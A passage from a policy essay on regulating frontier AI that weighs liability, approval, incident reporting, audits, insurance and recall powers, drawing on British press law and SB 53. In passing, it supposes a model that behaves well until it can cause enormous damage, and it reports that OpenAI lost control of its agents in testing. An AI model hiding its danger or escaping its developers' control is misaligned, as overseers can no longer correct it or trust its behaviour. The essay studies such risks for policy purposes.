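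A legislature could instead make the developer pay the money to the government as a penalty. The limits on punitive damages might not apply in the same way, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and a developer fined $100 billion for an accident that did $100 million in harm would certainly challenge the fine.

#### What if no smaller harm comes first?

The less likely the smaller harm is, the larger the award has to be. If the $100 million harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the award must be $1 trillion, which is everything the developer has. If the harm is any less likely, the developer cannot pay the full award and is judgment-proof again. In this example, the plan therefore works only if the smaller harm is at least ten times as likely as the disaster.

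Weil admits that his plan fails if smaller harms are unlikely to occur before a disaster. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, for example, courts would have no smaller case to decide first. He also agreed with a reader that the plan might lead developers to eliminate the smaller harms without doing much to prevent the disaster. His formula partly guards against this. If a developer halves the chance of the smaller harm and leaves the larger risk alone, the punitive award doubles, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same. But this protection ends once the award exceeds what the developer can pay.

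The jury would also have to estimate N. Weil argues that a jury can do this better than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But he says elsewhere that the smaller harm should not lead experts to raise their estimate of the disaster's probability, since the developer could not have known of that harm when it released the model. He thinks the failure mainly helps experts decide which routes to disaster to examine. The estimate is still a forecast of the kind an approval agency would have to make.

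Weil still supports the plan. According to Harvard College (2026), he was due to present it there in February 2026, along with proposals for strict liability and compulsory insurance.

### How likely are large harms?

Nobody has measured the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster, and the probabilities in these examples are invented. Most of the evidence published in 2025 and 2026 is about what models can do, which only partly determines the risk.

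That evidence has become more worrying. Ramakrishnan cites a December 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded rapid gains in abilities that matter for safety. He also cites Anthropic's report that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. These developments changed his mind. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he wrote that they "are now emerging" and that liability and penalties could not remain the main protection for much longer.

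The ability to cause harm does not by itself show that disaster is likely. Finding a flaw in software also helps the people who repair it, and attackers have to get past people trying to stop them. Kierans and colleagues, who favour much stricter oversight, concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear compared with those of nuclear energy.

We have better evidence about small failures. OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents in testing, which suggests that warnings may be common. That is encouraging for Weil's plan, but an incident in a company's test environment usually injures no one who could sue.

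We can identify the judgment-proof problem without knowing the exact probability of harm. A $2 billion precaution against a $10 trillion harm is worth taking for society if it cuts the chance of that harm by at least 0.02 percentage points, but a developer with $1 trillion to lose would need a cut of at least 0.2 points. Liability alone does not give the developer enough reason to take a precaution whose effect falls between those two figures. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.02 per cent can reasonably ignore this gap, because no $2 billion precaution would then be worth taking.

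### The case against approval

An approval agency can act before harm occurs, and it does not depend on developers being able to pay for the damage. But it still has to tell dangerous models from safe ones. American drug approval began with a danger that was easy to detect. According to *Certified Safe*, a company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A simple toxicity test would have detected the poison. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

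No such test exists for frontier AI. Weil argues that no set of rules could guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of ability. He adds that regulation is good at making companies adopt known precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for inventing new ones. His claim about liability is convincing for harms that developers could pay for. For larger harms, liability gives developers too little reason to either buy precautions or invent them, because they could not pay the full damages.

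An ignorant agency may also refuse too much. Weil's example is nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal or gas. He says American safety rules have almost entirely stifled its development since the 1970s. Reactors also became expensive for other reasons, so regulators deserve only part of the blame. But where coal plants ran in place of reactors, their pollution killed some people, and that harm is irreversible too.

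Refusing or delaying an AI model could cause similar losses. If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a treatment six months sooner, some patients will die waiting. Strict liability could also keep useful models off the market, which is one of Ramakrishnan's objections to it.

On the invented figures, a 0.10 per cent chance of a $10 trillion harm has an expected cost of $10 billion. Even a review that removed the whole risk would do more harm than good if it delayed the model by six months and the delay cost the public more than $10 billion. A popular model might be worth that much to the public over six months, but people could keep using older models in the meantime, so they would lose only the value of the improvement.

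In this calculation, enough smaller benefits could offset $10 trillion of damage. That is reasonable for property damage, but not for extinction. Extinction would also end every later benefit, whereas a treatment delayed by six months can still save everyone who falls ill after it arrives.

A wrongful delay also harms the public less if it applies only to publishing the weights. People may still be able to use the model through the developer's servers, and the developer can publish the weights later.

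## What lies between approval and liability alone?

Between 1712 and 1819, Parliament taxed newspapers, made printers identify themselves and made publishers pledge money against future fines. None of these measures required an official to read a text before publication. Several current AI laws and proposals likewise impose duties on developers before anything goes wrong but do not make them wait for permission.

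### Stamps, names and bonds

The Stamp Act of 1712 charged a halfpenny on each copy of a newspaper printed on half a sheet or less, a penny on a full sheet, and a shilling on every advertisement. The rates were the same for honest and libellous papers, so the tax did not deter any particular offence, and victims of libel received none of the revenue. It mainly made cheap papers more expensive. Publishers found that a paper of a sheet and a half was taxed as a pamphlet, at a much lower rate, and Parliament did not close this loophole until 1725. By 1815 the duty was fourpence a copy, which made lawful newspapers too expensive for most labourers. Radicals sold unstamped papers in the 1830s, and magistrates jailed hundreds of sellers.

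The 1712 Act also required pamphlets to carry the name and address of a printer or publisher, but ministers were still hunting for the people behind anonymous print in 1763. A 1798 law made them much easier to trace. A newspaper's printer, publisher and main owners had to swear to their names and addresses at the Stamp Office before publishing it, and the office also received a signed copy of every issue. Prosecutors and private people suing for damages could use the sworn statement to prove who had published a libel. In 1799 Parliament made printers register their presses and put their name and address on most of what they printed, or face a fine of £20 a copy. They also had to keep a copy marked with the name of whoever had ordered the work. John Locke had asked for something similar a century earlier.

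Parliament introduced the bonds in 1819, after the Manchester killings. Anyone starting a newspaper or a cheap political periodical had to pledge £300 in London, or £200 elsewhere, towards any future fine for blasphemous or seditious libel, and find sureties for the same amount. In 1830 Parliament raised the sums and extended the bonds to cover damages won by private victims. The bonds helped to guarantee payment, but they didn't cover the largest fines in full. Richard Carlile was fined £1,500 in 1819, of which a London bond and its sureties would have covered £600. The bonds also kept out publishers without propertied friends to act as sureties, which suited ministers who feared the cheap radical press.

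Like licensing, registration and the bond were conditions of lawful publishing. But the officials who took the names and pledges had no power to refuse a paper because of what it might print.

### Published plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does for AI some of what the 1798 law did for newspapers. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains that those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing their safety standards and how they assess risk. Before deploying a model, they must also publish a report that describes how far outside evaluators took part in the assessment, but neither document needs anyone's approval.

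Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

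SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law holds each company to its own promises, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state also has no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

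New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The public has seen little of what SB 53 has produced so far. The Office of Emergency Services will not publish anonymised summaries of incidents until 2027, and the law exempts the incident reports from public records requests. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law also leaves out harms such as disinformation and discrimination.

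Europe's experience suggests companies may not report every incident. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers. Both incidents also happened before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking the rules on these models.

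*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Ziosi and her colleagues argue that acting too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed, so the state should let companies design their own precautions and then check the companies' claims. SB 53 still has large gaps for a law whose purpose is verification, and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

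The published frameworks may still matter in court. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that the catastrophic risk standard gives judges "a duty of care" they can evaluate. The hospital group from the earlier example could show a jury that the developer had ignored its own framework, which is much easier to prove than what a careful developer would have done.

### Outside audits

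An audit is meant to supply the check that SB 53 lacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to test whether the developer was following its own framework. The developer would publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials. Failure to comply could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

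Congress has not passed the bill, so federal audits still depend on promises. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to give researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

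Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, likes independent testing but worries about who pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top ratings. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient.

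ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private firms later. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk. ARI's reason for this order is that a private market for independent assurance does not yet exist. Government examiners would avoid the rating agencies' conflict of interest, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the job.

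### Compulsory insurance

A rule requiring insurance would serve the same purpose as the 1819 bonds. A developer could not lawfully release a model without first buying a set amount of cover. American nuclear plants already operate under such a rule, which requires $500 million of private cover for each site. SB 53 contains no similar requirement.

Insurance can make a developer take care even when the developer could not pay for the harm on its own. Ketan Ramakrishnan's developer, from the earlier example, has $5 billion and must choose between three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion harm. Suppose strict liability applies and an insurer checks the programme and sets the premium at exactly what it expects to pay out. For each programme, the table adds its cost, the premium and the developer's own expected loss.

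| Compulsory cover | Basic programme ($10 million, 1 per cent risk) | Advanced programme ($50 million, 0.5 per cent risk) | Comprehensive programme ($200 million, 0.1 per cent risk) | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million | Basic |
| $20 billion | $260 million | $175 million | $225 million | Advanced |
| $200 billion | $2,010 million | $1,050 million | $400 million | Comprehensive |

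The insurer's money would also still be there for victims after the developer's shares had collapsed.

But this result depends on an insurer that can judge the programme and price the risk. Lorica doubts that anyone can price risks that are hard to measure and have so little history. If the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did, full cover would remove the developer's reason to be careful. The early signs are poor, because American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A $200 billion policy is also far larger than any one insurer could sell. A smaller compulsory policy could still pay for an attack like the one on the hospitals, but it might shut out small developers, as the bonds shut out poor publishers.

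### The power to recall a model

California dropped a shutdown requirement when it replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53. A House bill revived the idea in July 2026 and would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so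 deliberately would be a crime.

The June order against Fable 5, the only American recall so far, had no such time limit and might not have met the bill's test. If the weaknesses that Amazon's researchers found were as ordinary as Anthropic says, the Secretary would have struggled to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk, but they might still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a model from foreign users.

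The power covers internal use, so officials could have used it to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack if they had known about the danger in time, but it would not let them retrieve weights that had already been published.

### The economic case for using both

Steven Shavell's 1984 companion paper combines rules with liability, and invented figures can show how the mix would work. Suppose a regulator oversees two developers and can't tell which is riskier. An accident would do $30 million of harm at one and $300 million at the other. Each developer has a 10 per cent chance of an accident if it spends nothing on care, 5 per cent if it spends $1 million and 3 per cent if it spends $4 million. Victims sue successfully 60 per cent of the time.

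| Policy | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Nothing | $4 million | $16.0 million |
| A $4 million standard alone | $4 million | $4 million | $17.9 million |
| A $1 million minimum plus liability | $1 million | $4 million | $15.5 million |

Under liability alone, the safer developer takes too little care because it often escapes lawsuits. A strict standard alone makes that developer spend more on safety than its risk justifies. Combining liability with a minimum standard makes the safer developer take more care, while the fear of lawsuits still leads the riskier developer to do more than the minimum.

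If the riskier developer instead has only $50 million to lose, it stops at the $1 million minimum, and the combined policy costs $18.5 million. The regulator would do better to impose the $4 million standard on both developers, and lawsuits would then add nothing. For harms that would leave a developer judgment-proof, the regulator therefore has to rely mainly on the minimum.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason for combining regulation and liability in the *American Economic Review* in 1990. They argued that a company that is very unsure what a court will call negligent may take too little care, because extra spending does not reliably protect it from losing in court. A regulatory minimum can correct this. Their argument fits AI well because courts have hardly begun to say what reasonable care means for a frontier developer.

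### Could compliance become a shield?

Both economic arguments depend on the assumption that a company meeting the minimum can still lose in court. If compliance protected companies from lawsuits, the riskier developer in the example would spend only $1 million.

In American negligence law, compliance with a safety rule is usually evidence of care but not conclusive proof. A statute can change that. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claim over a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and Congress had forbidden states to add their own requirements. Congress had not written a similar ban for prescription drugs, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a musician who lost part of her arm because of an injection keep her damages from the drug company, even though the same agency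 had approved the drug's label.

Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. AI companies selling to the Pentagon may try to use this defence.

ARI wants federal rules to create no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability. A developer could fairly reply that it should get something in return for submitting to an expensive audit. A sensible compromise is to let the jury see the audit and decide how much it proves. But the jury may find the audit very persuasive, in which case a lenient auditor would weaken the lawsuit as well as the inspection.

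### Three federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places the most demanding duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a federally licensed verifier, who could inspect unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence, except that the verifier would apply it before an accident. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

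The bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had checked proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. This is a good answer to the rating agency problem, although it works only after a failure comes to light. A weaker part of the bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. A small company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply could stay outside the rules until Congress changed the law.

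*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", and the bill leaves most decisions about release to developers. But it would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It preserved generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, so developers have some reason to want a single rule. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked senators, in a letter published by ARI (2026), not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.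 Obernolte has not formally joined her version.

Anthropic's own bill, written in October 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same figures. The attack on the hospitals, with $40 million in losses and one disabled patient, falls far below these thresholds, so ordinary liability would still have to deal with most of the harm such a company might cause.

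*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short document that names no author, proposes closer supervision. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and test models during development. According to the framework, courts now face more uncertainty about liability because no common standards exist. Its scale would give them a better common standard than the FRONTIER Act's broad comparison of risks and benefits.

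Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the framework contains no explicit power to stop a release. Its liability provisions cover only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and only companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems. They would limit the military suppliers' protection from liability, but would not reach companies that were merely careless or help the hospitals.

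Two newer bills go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but criticise its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could halt a dangerous model but would have to identify the danger without most of the testing the bill requires.
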